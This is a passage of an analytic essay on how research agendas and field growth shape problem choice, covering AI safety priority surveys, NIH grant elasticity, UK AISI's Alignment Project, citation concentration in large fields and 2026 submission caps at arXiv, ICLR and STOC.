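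At the security workshop, the same group rated the whole list, though individuals skipped some projects. This makes the scores easier to compare, but the same person had to judge both hardware and foreign policy, and probably knew only one of them well.

The way the organisers divide a subject also affects the ranking. Six of the top ten areas in O'Brien and colleagues' survey concern tests for dangerous abilities. This may reflect a real preference, but the survey also split such tests into several areas. As a single area, they could have taken only one place, and five other areas would have moved into the top ten. Broad areas have a different advantage, because solving all the problems of "interpretability" would help more than solving one of them.

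Some options are missing from a list because of its scope. The deterrence strategy, which ranked first for importance at the workshop, couldn't have appeared in the survey or either Singapore text because all three leave out policy. The survey's definition of severe harm could also lower an area's rating. Casper and Mindermann report a large increase in AI-generated sexual images made without the subject's consent. These images do terrible harm to individuals, but they may never reach the survey's threshold of 100 deaths or $10 billion in costs, so a respondent who followed the definition strictly would have had to rate research on them low in importance.

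A conclusion deserves more weight when different methods lead to it. Both the survey and the workshop found confidential computing very important and difficult to make progress on, despite their different questions and scales. But the two groups weren't fully independent, and experts who have read the same reports may share the same mistakes. O'Brien and colleagues cite work led by Sella Nevo as an example of research on protecting weights, and *AI Security Priorities* lists Nevo as a senior author.

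### Agreement and accuracy

More people and more discussion don't necessarily produce agreement. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, researchers at MIT asked 272 experts from 37 countries to assess 24 kinds of risk from AI in late 2025. The experts answered anonymously in three rounds and could see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. When they named their three greatest concerns, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice. Random picks would have given each risk about 12.5%. Experts might agree more about research than about risks, but the result makes it hard to believe that three or four people can reliably identify the single best research area out of 105.

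Even if the experts agreed completely, they could still be wrong. One way to judge a ranking is to see what it missed. O'Brien and colleagues left out 29 areas because too few experts had rated them to produce a score, not because the experts had judged them unimportant. These included tests of how well AI can do AI research. The survey closed in March 2025. By July 2026, Casper and Mindermann were reporting that companies used AI throughout their organisations to develop new models and check their safety, and they wanted better measures of how much of this research AI was doing. O'Brien and colleagues recognise that such surveys go out of date quickly, and suggest one that people could update continuously.

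Funders could also test the tractability ratings directly, because each one is a forecast of what $10 million would achieve in two years. A funder could give that amount to three areas with high ratings and three with low ones, then ask independent judges which had made significant progress. This would cost $60 million, and the results would still be uncertain because six areas is a small sample. A cheaper test could use grants that funders are already making. Experts would forecast the results of each grant before the work began, and funders would later compare the forecasts with what the researchers achieved.

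## Do published agendas change what researchers work on?

An accurate ranking of problems helps only if somebody acts on it, and it's hard to find out whether anybody has. Citations are the easiest thing to count, but a researcher may choose a project first and look for an agenda to cite afterwards. Movement of people or money to the listed problems is better evidence, though the problems may still go unsolved.

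### The hundred conservation questions, ten years on

In 2009, William Sutherland and his colleagues published a well-known list of 100 questions for conservation research. *Ten-year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation* (Jucker, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) found that other publications had cited the list 229 times by July 2016, and that 70 of those citations were used to justify research on one of its topics. Even those 70 are weak evidence that the list changed what researchers worked on. Gläser and Laudel describe how researchers sometimes make a project appear to fit a funder's priorities better than it does, and citing a list of priorities is an easy way to do that.

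Jucker and colleagues then looked at how important each question still seemed and how much research people had done on it. To measure importance, they surveyed conservation scientists and practitioners. Each of the 222 respondents rated ten randomly chosen questions on how much an answer would help conservation worldwide. To measure research effort, they counted review papers published since 2009, because a topic usually needs a fair amount of research before anyone reviews it. Their searches returned 23,611 reviews. They checked the titles and abstracts of 6,934 and judged 2,142 to be relevant, from which they estimated an average of 53 reviews per question.

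This method can't show how many of the hundred questions researchers answered or even made progress on, because fifty reviews of a question could all conclude that nobody knows the answer. Jucker and colleagues don't give either number.

Twenty-one of the hundred questions count as "knowledge gaps", meaning they rank in the upper half for importance and the lower half for research effort. That number mostly follows from the definition, so it shouldn't be read as a failure rate. If importance and effort were unrelated, about 25 questions would fall into both halves, however much research people had done. The results for particular subjects are more informative. Respondents gave questions about freshwater habitats some of the highest ratings, but these questions had relatively few reviews. A separate search found 72% more recent publications on conserving marine life than on conserving freshwater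 life. Being on the list wasn't enough to attract researchers to freshwater questions.

Other questions did attract a lot of research, but the list may not have been the reason. Four of the ten most studied concerned climate change, which many people would have studied anyway. Across all hundred, questions rated more important tended to have more reviews, though the correlation was weak (0.29, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Jucker and colleagues suggest that researchers may work hardest on the problems that matter most, or that people may think a problem matters because they have read a lot about it. Respondents did give higher ratings to topics they knew well. Either explanation could hold even if nobody had read the list, and the study did not compare the listed questions with ones that Sutherland's group left out.

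### What it costs to change a scientist's direction

In *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020), Kyle Myers came closer to measuring an effect by studying calls for proposals, which leave a record of who applied. The calls came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and each set aside roughly $2–3 million for a narrow topic such as brain tumours in children. Myers used software to score how similar each call was to each scientist's earlier papers, based on shared terms, with more weight on rare ones. Scientists applied in about one in 1,800 of the roughly 20 million pairings of a scientist with a call.

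Myers estimated how much money makes up for a given amount of unfamiliarity by comparing how similarity and money each affected who applied. He also had to allow for competition, because a large call attracts more applicants, which lowers everyone's chance of winning. A simple comparison would therefore understate how much scientists care about money.

He estimated that a funder must offer four times as much money in expectation to move a scientist's research by one standard deviation. "In expectation" means the size of the grant multiplied by the chance of winning it. A scientist with a 10% chance of winning $1 million can expect $100,000 on average. To quadruple that, the funder could raise the chance to 40% or the grant to $4 million.

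One standard deviation is a fairly small change in research topic. In Myers's example, scientists who have just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys could next test a dengue vaccine in the same species or work on a DNA vaccine against a monkey virus related to HIV. The second project is about one standard deviation further from their old work than the first, although an outsider would call both vaccine research on monkeys.

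An early version of Myers's paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that getting a scientist to change their research by one standard deviation costs an extra $1 million a year. In *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), Myers wrote that scientists would expect roughly $4 million for a 30% change in their research, much more than NIH awards through any of its common types of grant. The scientists who are easiest to attract already work on nearly the same thing as the call. According to the American Economic Association, being in the top 1% for similarity to a call had about 100 times as much effect on whether a scientist applied as being at the 80th percentile.

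Winning a grant did change researchers' work. Myers compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on NIH's budget. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call. In 2019 Myers wrote that both changes faded after four to five years, but in slides for a 2024 course, *The Economics of Science*, he answered "yes" to whether redirections persist. The paper's appendix covers only the five years after the decision, so the effect of a grant on the rest of a career remains uncertain.

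Funding a change in research direction can be worthwhile even when it is expensive. Myers found that the targeted grants seemed to go to more productive scientists, which may more than offset the extra cost.

His estimate has several limits. It comes from American biomedical research, where a single piece of laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000, and from a time when NIH used calls on a fairly small scale. NIH staff told him they used the calls to fill gaps in what they were funding. If scientists had avoided those topics for reasons unrelated to their past work, his estimate would exaggerate the cost of changing direction.

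*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), a study of machine learning researchers during the rise of deep learning, found that they also tended to stay fairly close to their earlier work, even though changing subjects might be easier for AI researchers, many of whom need only new software and some computing time. In the largest group, 25–50% of researchers' work overlapped with what they had done before, and their output was below the field's average. Those who kept rigidly to their old subjects went on publishing but produced less influential work. Some of them may have wanted to change but been deterred by the time it takes to learn new methods, or by funders who prefer the next step in an established project.

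Most published agendas offer no money, so if Myers's results apply to them, they will mainly attract researchers who were already close to the topic. But a good argument might convince a researcher that another problem is more worth solving, whereas money only compensates her for the trouble of changing direction. Myers's study didn't test how often arguments persuade researchers in this way.

### What the Alignment Project paid for

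UK AISI offered funding alongside its published alignment questions. The Alignment Project opened for applications on 30 July 2025 and closed six weeks later, according to UK AISI's *How to apply*. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The organisers shortlisted 101 applications and in February 2026 announced 60 grants, which went to fewer than 8% of applications.

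By then, new partners had increased the fund from £15 million to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Individual grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* puts the total awarded at over £27 million, or about £450,000 per project. The fund was large for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year.

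UK AISI's announcement lists mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science among the fields of the funded projects. It doesn't break down the 800 applicants by field, so readers can't tell which disciplines responded most or whether the most detailed questions attracted the most proposals.

Two of the funded projects suggest how outsiders can contribute without changing direction much. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are economists who study how rules, incentives and information affect behaviour. They and their colleagues will apply those tools to AI systems, including to the question of what a system should remember and what it should deliberately forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford will test a training method whose outcomes should be easier to predict, using a technique Silverstein had already helped develop. Because UK AISI had translated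 its problems for each discipline, these researchers could keep their methods and change only what they applied them to. By Myers's estimate, that should be much cheaper than persuading an economist to become a computer scientist.

The grants don't show how much the published questions mattered. UK AISI published the questions and offered the money together, and it also accepted proposals on problems that weren't on its list. Some applicants had probably planned similar work already. One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, for a safe AI system of its own design. It may speed up LawZero's work without changing what LawZero works on. UK AISI said at the launch that it had deliberately focused on areas it thought AI safety researchers underrated, so a fair measure of success is whether more people now work on those areas.

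For a separate programme, the Challenge Fund, UK AISI's *Grants* asks for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". This is the right criterion, but every applicant knows to say that their research meets it.

The Alignment Project has shifted funding and has probably changed what some researchers work on. It is too early to say whether it will solve problems, because the first projects received their grants less than a year ago.

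### Ranked areas and actual work

Another way to look for an effect is to compare what experts recommend with what researchers do. O'Brien and colleagues surveyed experts in early 2025 to rank areas of AI safety research, and Arb Research reviewed that year's technical work.

The survey and the review match fairly well on testing. Tests for dangerous abilities fill much of the survey's top ten, and the review has a group of entries on them. The match is weaker on interpretability. Feature and circuit analysis ranked low in the survey, but interpretability has a large group of entries in the review, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all employed people to work on it. This mismatch may not reflect a wider gap between experts and practice, because few people rated circuit analysis and they disagreed about it.

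The comparison is very rough because the survey divides research by subject, while the review divides it by approach and lists the people following each one. For example, the survey's third-ranked area combines tests for deception, scheming, persuasion and models' awareness of their situation, which the review spreads over several entries. One team can appear under more than one approach, and a long entry doesn't necessarily mean that many people work on that approach. Engineers who wouldn't call themselves AI safety researchers do much of the work on securing hardware, so a review of AI safety could easily miss them.

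Even an exact match wouldn't show that the ranking had influenced anyone, because many of the teams in the review had chosen their subjects before the survey closed. Existing research may also influence the ranking. If experts rate familiar topics more highly, as the conservation scientists did, a field that already has many researchers will tend to rank highly in a survey.

### Why agendas fail to bind

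An agenda often fails to change anything because it has no budget. Conservation scientists agreed that freshwater habitats were important, but the list of a hundred questions came with no money to study them. Funders rarely pay for researchers to change subject. Myers wrote in 2019 that he knew of no grant whose purpose was simply to let scientists change the focus of their laboratories. Funders almost always award grants for results, and a scientist who spends a year learning a new field produces few.

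An agenda also needs someone to update it, notice when a question has been answered, and find money for the next round. In February 2026 the UK government's press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* said that a second round of the Alignment Project would open that summer. By August, the project's website said that UK AISI was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. Geoffrey Irving and others from the alignment team had left in June to start Resolution. The website gives no reason for the change, so the departures may be unrelated. A mathematician who had spent the spring preparing a proposal for the second round would have had to look for another funder.

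Researchers may agree with an agenda and still have good personal reasons to ignore it. Employers and journals reward people for work in their own discipline, and *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that the penalty for changing discipline starts as early as PhD applications. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline seemed to remove about three-quarters of the disadvantage, but the students who changed discipline and enrolled were still less likely to graduate, and no more likely to produce exceptional research. Researchers who follow an agenda into a new field take this risk, usually without being offered a job at the end.

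AI can also change faster than researchers can act on an agenda. The Alignment Project announced its grants nearly seven months after it opened, and many recipients then had to hire people before they could start. A question about river fish will probably still be worth answering after such a delay, but one about the weaknesses of a particular kind of language model may not be if companies have stopped using it.

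Researchers may solve a problem and find that nobody adopts the solution, as happened with Japan's fifth-generation computers. Bergemann and Morris's project aims to give policymakers and AI developers better tools for governing AI systems, but they will have to choose to use them. OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic all support the Alignment Project, which may make them more likely to read the results. Their support doesn't commit them to building anything differently, and they may be less willing to do so if a safer design is slower or more expensive.

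### How to test an agenda's effect

Measuring an agenda's effect requires estimating what researchers would have done without it. One good way to do this is to compare the questions on a list with similar ones that narrowly missed it. Sutherland's group chose its hundred questions from a much longer list, so there should have been many that narrowly missed.

Suppose that before the list appeared, researchers published ten papers a year on the listed questions and ten on the near misses. Five years later, they publish 25 a year on the listed questions and 20 on the near misses. The growth in the near misses suggests that ten of the 15 extra papers a year on the listed questions would have appeared anyway, so the list accounts for about five. Without the near misses for comparison, the list would be credited with all 15.

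Even five papers a year could be an overestimate, because the list may have drawn people away from the near misses. Each paper that moves from a near miss to a listed question widens the gap by two. In the extreme case, 2.5 papers a year moved from near misses to listed questions and the field gained no papers overall. A careful researcher would therefore also ask people who took up a listed question what they had stopped working on.

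UK AISI could run a similar test on its own grants. Of the 101 shortlisted proposals, 41 didn't get money. The Institute could follow those applicants for five years to see how many did the research anyway, and compare them with funded applicants whose proposals had received similar scores. This would measure the effect of the money. To measure the effect of a list by itself, a funder could write 40 questions of similar quality, publish 20 chosen at random, and see two years later whether more people had started work on those than on the other 20. The funder would have to withhold 20 useful questions for two years. If it didn't want to do that, it could publish all 40 and reserve money for a random 20, which would show how much the money adds to the effect of the list.

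None of these comparisons would show whether anyone had solved the problems. To find that out, a funder would need to write down in advance what counts as an answer and use independent assessors who didn't know which questions had been on the list. An assessor could decide whether researchers now know how much unploughed field edges increase skylark numbers on wheat farms, but it would be much harder to decide whether researchers had reduced the systematic errors of human judges "as far as possible".

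## What does growth in the number of researchers do to a field's choice of problems?

A field with more good problems than researchers seems bound to benefit from more researchers. A hundred people can study problems that ten had to leave alone, and a subject that interests one person in a thousand will probably attract somebody in a field of five thousand. Governments and universities mostly act on this view when they measure success by counting scientists and papers. According to Jisc and Elsevier (2026), the world's research output has grown eightfold in fifty years. Nick Fowler, an executive at Elsevier, called having more researchers "something to welcome". He has a commercial reason to say this, because Elsevier sells journals, but most people would probably agree with him.

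Growth in the number of researchers widens a field's choice of problems only if the newcomers spread out, and they may instead crowd onto popular problems for credit. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) argues that a large field can also get stuck because people have limited attention.

### How new papers get in each other's way

*Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (Rangarajan and Krishnan, 2026) reports that NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, accepted fewer than 100 papers in 1987 and about 4,500 in 2024. Spending five minutes on each paper would have taken about a day in 1987 and more than nine working weeks in 2024, so readers now have to take shortcuts.

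In Chu and Evans's account, overloaded readers and reviewers make sense of a new paper by relating it to papers they already know. A paper that resembles nothing familiar takes more effort to understand than one that improves a famous method, so reviewers are more likely to reject it and readers to skip it. Researchers learn to present their work in relation to famous papers and avoid ideas they can't present that way, so overload can affect which problems they choose before they write a paper.

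New ideas can also block each other. An idea normally spreads gradually, as a few specialists cite it and their readers find it in the references. Chu and Evans compare this to dropping sand on a pile. A single grain can occasionally start an avalanche across the whole pile if the pile settles after each grain, but when sand pours in quickly, many small slides interfere with one another and none gets far. If a hundred promising ideas appear in the same month, each may win over a few specialists without becoming known across the field.

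Better summaries and search tools should help more with overload than with blocking, because a researcher who understands all hundred ideas can still work on only one or two.

### Citations in 241 subjects

Chu and Evans tested their theory on about 90 million papers, published between 1960 and 2014 in 241 subjects, and the 1.8 billion citations among them. They measured a field's size by the number of papers it published in a year. In electrical and electronic engineering, one of the largest fields, citations became more concentrated as the field grew.

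| Papers published in the year | Citations going to the top 0.1% of papers | To the top 1% | To the least-cited half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 3.5% | 11.9% | just over 20% |
| 100,000 | 5.7% | 16.7% | just over 20% |

The most-cited papers also change less from year to year in a large field. Chu and Evans ranked each subject's 50 most-cited papers and compared the ranking with the next year's, using a correlation that equals 1 if the order stays the same and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The correlation averages 0.25 for a field that publishes 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 for one that publishes 100,000. In the largest fields, the top papers get as many citations each year as they did the year before, while those just outside the top 1% get about 17% fewer each year.

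New papers in a large field rarely join the top group, and those that do get there quickly, which fits the sandpile comparison. Among papers from 1980 that eventually reached the top 0.1%, the typical one took nine years in a field with 1,000 papers a year and less than one year in a field with 100,000.

Experienced researchers seem to change their citation habits when there is more to read. In their *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans followed the same people over time in electrical engineering. When the field was ten times larger, a citation by the same author was about two percentage points more likely to go to a paper in the top 1%. The effect is small, but it suggests that the shift toward top papers doesn't come only from younger researchers who learned to cite the classics.

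### Is size the cause?

Large fields tend to be old, which makes the effects of size and time hard to separate. A young field might also try many directions, settle on a few excellent papers, and attract more people because of them, in which case the famous papers caused the growth. Chu and Evans can't rule this out. When they compared each subject with itself in different years and allowed for the passage of time, a tenfold increase in papers raised the year-to-year correlation by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. Going from 1,000 papers to 100,000 takes two tenfold increases, which would account for 0.18 of the total rise of 0.49. Size still seems to matter, but more than half of the difference between small and large fields has other causes.

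Luck also affects rankings more in a small field. Suppose two papers average 12 and 10 citations a year. The second will get more citations than the first by chance in about three years out of ten. If they average 1,200 and 1,000, this will almost never happen. Rankings should therefore be steadier in large fields even if researchers are just as open to new ideas. Chance doesn't explain why the top papers' share of citations grows, so that growth is stronger evidence that researchers in large fields are less open to new ideas.

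Chu and Evans also report that new papers disrupt existing work less often in large fields. The share with a positive disruption score falls from 49% at 1,000 papers a year to 13% at 100,000. The score uses three groups of later papers:

- *i* papers cite the new paper but none of the older works it cites.
- *j* papers cite both.
- *k* papers cite only the older works.

The score is (*i* − *j*) / (*i* + *j* + *k*). It is based on the assumption that a paper has replaced its predecessors if later researchers cite it without citing them.

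The disruption score depends on how many references later papers include. Suppose five later papers cite only the new paper, three cite both it and the older works, and two cite only the older works. The score is (5 − 3) / 10 = 0.2. If three of the first five had longer reference lists that included one of the older works, the score would be (2 − 6) / 10 = −0.4, even though nobody had changed their mind about the new paper. Reference lists have become much longer. Rangarajan and Krishnan found an average of about 11 references in NeurIPS papers from 1987 and 61 in those from 2022. Alexander Petersen, Felber Arroyave and Fabio Pammolli have criticised the score because of this growth, which they call citation inflation.

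Errors in the data can have a similar effect. If a database is missing a paper's references, later papers can't appear to cite them, so the paper gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. In 2024 Vincent Holst and colleagues argued that such records explained the decline in disruptiveness across science that Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk had reported in 2023. Park and his colleagues defended their result. Chu and Evans used scores from a different study, so these errors may affect those scores less. Four of Chu and Evans's six predictions don't use the score.

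A field can keep moving while its list of most-cited papers stays the same. Chu and Evans point out that the same article has been the most cited in molecular biology every year since 1982, and hardly anyone would call that field stagnant. The article describes a way to measure protein. Biologists cite it to name a tool they used, and the problem they used it on may be completely new.

Finally, the study measures growth in papers, which can increase faster than the number of researchers. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!*, estimate that the number of university faculty working in AI nearly doubled in a decade, while the average number of papers each published also doubled, to more than 4.5 a year. Together, these changes would roughly quadruple the number of papers. If the problem is that there are too many papers to read, doubling the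 number of researchers would not make it worse as long as each published half as much.

### Computer science after the Transformer

Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, looked for a similar narrowing in computer science. Evans worked on both studies, so they aren't fully independent. The researchers collected 7.2 million papers from 1990 to 2025 and used software to pick ten keywords from each abstract, favouring words that appeared often in that abstract but not in most others. For each year, they counted how many papers had each keyword and calculated the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all keywords are equally common and approaches 1 when one dominates.

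The Gini coefficient stayed at about 0.26 until 2017 and then rose to 0.33 within eight years. A field with only four keywords would have a coefficient of 0.26 if they accounted for 41%, 30%, 19% and 10% of all uses, and 0.33 if the shares were 48%, 28%, 16% and 8%. The field would be noticeably more concentrated after such a change, but people would still work on all four subjects.

In 2017, researchers introduced the Transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. Over the next eight years, AI's share of computer science papers grew from 40% to more than 55%. Citations also became more unequally distributed, with their Gini coefficient rising from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69 before falling slightly.

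Keywords are an imperfect guide to ideas and a worse guide to problems. Researchers may use "transformer" in papers about translation, proteins and robots, so a field that has narrowed its methods may still be working on a wider range of problems. Writing habits have also changed. Rangarajan and Krishnan found that from around 2017 acronyms became more common in machine learning titles much faster than in titles elsewhere, and many researchers have used AI to help them write since late 2022. Lu and colleagues got the same result with five, ten or fifteen keywords per paper, but this check doesn't separate a change in vocabulary from a change in interests. The citation figures are more reassuring because they don't depend on wording.

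Lu and colleagues also followed individual researchers between three areas: AI, systems and theory. They assigned each person to the area of most of their papers that year, and found that 54% of about 919,000 changes of area were moves into AI. Even if the other 424,000 or so had all been moves out of AI, arrivals would have exceeded departures by about 70,000. AI therefore gained people, as it did in every year of the study, but the movement may have been less one-sided than "more than half" suggests.

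Some of the moves between areas probably involved little change in the work. The classification puts detecting phishing emails under AI and detecting network intruders under systems, so a security researcher could change area that way. Lu and colleagues say that people are most likely to move in mid-career, at age 31.8. But they count age from a researcher's first paper, so this would be more than three decades into a career, when many researchers are in their fifties.

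Chen and colleagues provide some support from a different source. They found that the number of faculty in systems and theory fell between 2023 and 2024, and suggest that AI may be drawing people away. But they count someone who works in two areas as half a person in each, so a systems professor who also takes up AI reduces the systems total by half a person, even if she does as much systems research as before.

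Lu and colleagues' boldest claim is that each breakthrough uses up the variety of ideas that the next one will need. They treat every noun as an idea. An idea counts as active once at least ten papers have used it in two successive years, and as dead after three years below that standard. New ideas became more common after AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, and again after the Transformer, but each rise was followed by a decline. The number of active ideas levelled off and dipped slightly in the first cycle, and fell more steeply in the second. This is surprising because, as a field grows, it becomes easier for any noun to appear in ten papers. However, the data end in December 2025, and if the catalogue was still missing some of that year's papers, ideas would seem to disappear. Lu and colleagues also say it is too early to be sure about the period since 2022.

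### Overloaded reviewers

Reviewers have limited attention, like other readers, and their decisions affect which work gets noticed. Lu and colleagues studied 73,089 reviews from 45 conferences and workshops and found that reviewers' average self-rated confidence in their judgement, on a scale from 0 to 5, fell from 3.9 in 2017 to 2.9 in 2025. Lu and colleagues suggest that many reviewers are new to AI, that others receive papers with AI methods they don't know well, and that matching papers with experts has become harder.

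The mix of conferences also changed. The sample includes reviews for the whole period only from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine learning conference. NeurIPS was added in 2021, and most of the others in 2023 or later. If reviewers at the conferences added later are less confident, average confidence would have fallen even if no one at ICLR had become less confident. Low confidence also isn't always bad, since a reviewer who admits to being unsure does less damage than one who is wrong and certain.

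Several large conferences now require people who submit more papers to review more. Lu and colleagues think this could narrow a field, and they built a simulation to show how. It runs for 120 rounds and has 100 scientists, each with a position on a map of topics. Five of them submit about 20 papers per round and the other 95 submit about two. Three reviewers score each paper and mark it down if it is far from their own interests. The best-scoring quarter are accepted, and scientists move towards the topics of the papers they have written, especially the accepted ones.

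Leaving aside the matching of reviewers to topics, the five prolific scientists would do about 5% of the reviewing if everyone were equally likely to review. A moderate version of the rule raises this to about 31%, close to their share of submissions. The accepted papers then cluster more tightly around the five scientists' interests.

Much of this result comes from the assumptions. The five prolific scientists start with very similar interests, while the rest are spread widely. If the five disagreed with one another as much as everyone else does, giving them more reviews would probably narrow the field much less. The simulation also represents poor quality as a paper's distance from its author's expertise, and it penalizes the same distance from a reviewer's interests 7.5 times as heavily. Every paper gets three reviewers with or without the rule, so the simulation leaves out the relief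 from overload that the rule is meant to provide. Lu and colleagues present the simulation as an illustration of what could happen, not as a prediction.

### When concentration pays

Researchers may be right to crowd around a method that works. If the Transformer gives better results on most problems, a good planner would also move many people to it, and the rapid improvement of AI models since 2017 suggests that the method deserved a lot of attention. Lu and colleagues accept that concentration can be efficient, but argue that a field can make full use of its best method and still keep enough variety to find the next one. They add that nobody can predict which neglected idea will become that next method.

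This is a good argument for keeping some people on other methods, but it doesn't establish how many. That would require an estimate of what the people who moved into AI would have discovered otherwise. Citations and keywords can't provide that estimate, so neither study can show that the present concentration is too high.

Lu and colleagues looked for the same cycle in structural biology, where there is some evidence that a dominant tool can widen the choice of problems. After the arrival of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, the number of new ideas rose only slightly, but the number of active ideas rose much more. They attribute this to AlphaFold revealing structures that other methods couldn't, which led biologists back to questions they had nearly abandoned.

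### Limits on submissions

In 2026 some institutions began to limit how many papers a person can submit. The best-known case is arXiv, a free online archive where AI researchers usually post papers before peer review. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Monthly submissions roughly doubled over the first eight years, then roughly doubled again in the next two. The September 2026 papers led to almost 9,000 requests for help from staff and moderators.

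Submissions to the archive's AI category grew more than sixfold in those two years, according to The Insider (2026). The number of AI researchers can't have grown nearly that fast. Boboris attributes some of the overall growth to AI tools, which make parts of research faster and easier. A field can therefore now face many of the difficulties of a larger one without adding researchers.

From 1 October 2026, arXiv limits each submitter to two new papers a month. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while the archive improves its moderation. Rejected papers count towards the limit, but a paper with several authors counts only against the person who uploads it. The blogger telescoper (2026) therefore expects large collaborations to get round the rule by having different members submit.

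Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv received a record 42,152 papers in October, 4% more than in September. Submissions that double every two years grow by about 3% a month, so there is no sign yet that the cap has slowed them, though one month is weak evidence. The cap could still help moderators. The Insider quotes Thomas Dietterich, chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that a fairly small share of authors send many poor papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time.

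Avasthi (2026) objects that the amount of science on the record now depends on how much time volunteer moderators have, when it should depend on how much science people are doing. She argues that AI tools and automated laboratories let a researcher get from one question to the next in days. But somebody still has to check the papers, and if moderators can't keep up, good work may wait in the same queue as bad. The objection will become stronger if arXiv finds a faster way to check papers but keeps the limit.

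According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, ICLR received 12,000 submissions for 2025, 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027. ICLR now accepts at most 20 papers from any author, and only one from an author who has never published at a major AI conference.

STOC, a leading conference on the theory of computing, had about 800 submissions in both 2025 and 2026. Its organisers worried that AI lets people solve important open problems without understanding them, and that such people couldn't answer questions about their results. For 2027 they introduced several rules, which STOC calls experiments:

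- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.
- Reviewers know who the authors are, and the papers are public.
- An author must record a talk of 20 to 30 minutes that explains the work.

Authors may use AI to write the paper and prepare the slides, but a human author has to give the talk. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. The organisers had expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or more without new rules. STOC's public list has 1,665, and nobody knows how many there would have been without the rules.

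### Do the limits change what people study?

arXiv's limit of 24 papers a year won't affect most researchers, since it is more than five times the average output that Chen and colleagues found among AI faculty. Someone who reaches it can either ask a co-author to upload the next paper or combine two short papers into one. Combining them would be an improvement, because moderators had complained about authors who split their work into several papers, but it wouldn't affect which problems those authors study.

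A stricter limit on submissions could change which problems researchers choose, sometimes for the worse. Suppose a newcomer has a safe idea with a 60% chance of acceptance at ICLR and a bold one with a 15% chance. She might submit both if she could, but the limit allows her only one. If her university only counts papers, she will choose the safe idea. If a bold success would help her career five times as much as a safe one, she will choose the bold idea, because it is worth 0.75 safe successes on average, compared with 0.6. Chu and Evans warned in 2021 that a limit on papers, without other changes to incentives, might discourage new ideas and favour low-risk work based on famous papers.

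The required talk at STOC is more likely to change what people work on. Anyone who asks an AI system to attack a famous problem in an unfamiliar area now has to learn the area well enough to explain the result. Some will, and others will return to problems they already understand, so fewer people should try every famous problem in turn. The requirement could also deter useful outsiders, such as the economists and physicists the Alignment Project recruited for their different tools.

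arXiv also now requires computer scientists to get review articles and position papers through peer review before posting them, The Decoder reports. Ordinary research papers are unaffected. The rule gives people less reason to generate review articles with AI, but it will also delay good ones, which overloaded readers need most.

Some of these effects should be measurable. If the limit changes problem choice, people who posted more than two papers a month to arXiv before October 2026 should shift topics more in the following year than people who posted fewer. Specialists would have to judge a sample of the papers, because a change in keywords might reflect only a change in vocabulary.

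Chu and Evans would rather change what researchers get rewarded for. They want the most prestigious journals to make room for work that depends less on famous papers, and universities to prefer fewer, deeper contributions. They also suggest that the field adopt a standard measure of novelty to help with these judgements. The disruption score would be a poor choice, because it needs years of later citations, and authors could raise their scores by citing fewer of the papers they built on.

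## How does a fast-growing field direct its newcomers, human and AI?

Newcomers choose their first research problem before limits on submissions affect them, usually with advice from a supervisor, an employer or a funder. AI safety has taken in many newcomers in a short time, and AI systems now do some of the research alongside them. Both groups mostly work on problems that someone else chose.

### How large is AI safety?

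In 2015 the people working on technical AI safety could nearly all have known one another. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) lists 70 organisations that have done such work, only five of which existed by then. At the sizes it gives, those five had 56 full-time equivalents. Fifty-six people form 1,540 pairs, few enough for news of a project to spread by conversation, whereas 1,100 people form more than 600,000.

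McAleese estimates that AI safety reached about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in 2025, with 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. In 2022 he had estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical. He used one of Google's AI tools to find organisations, visited their websites, and guessed how many people at each worked on safety. His list of organisations contains mistakes, such as counting Apart Research twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40.

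Some of the apparent growth comes from a longer list of organisations. The technical organisations on the 2025 list that already existed in 2022 total about 400 FTEs at their 2025 staffing levels, a hundred more than McAleese counted in 2022, though several were surely smaller then. Technical AI safety grew by about 15% a year if it started from 400 FTEs, or 26% if it started from 300. McAleese's fitted curve gives 21%.

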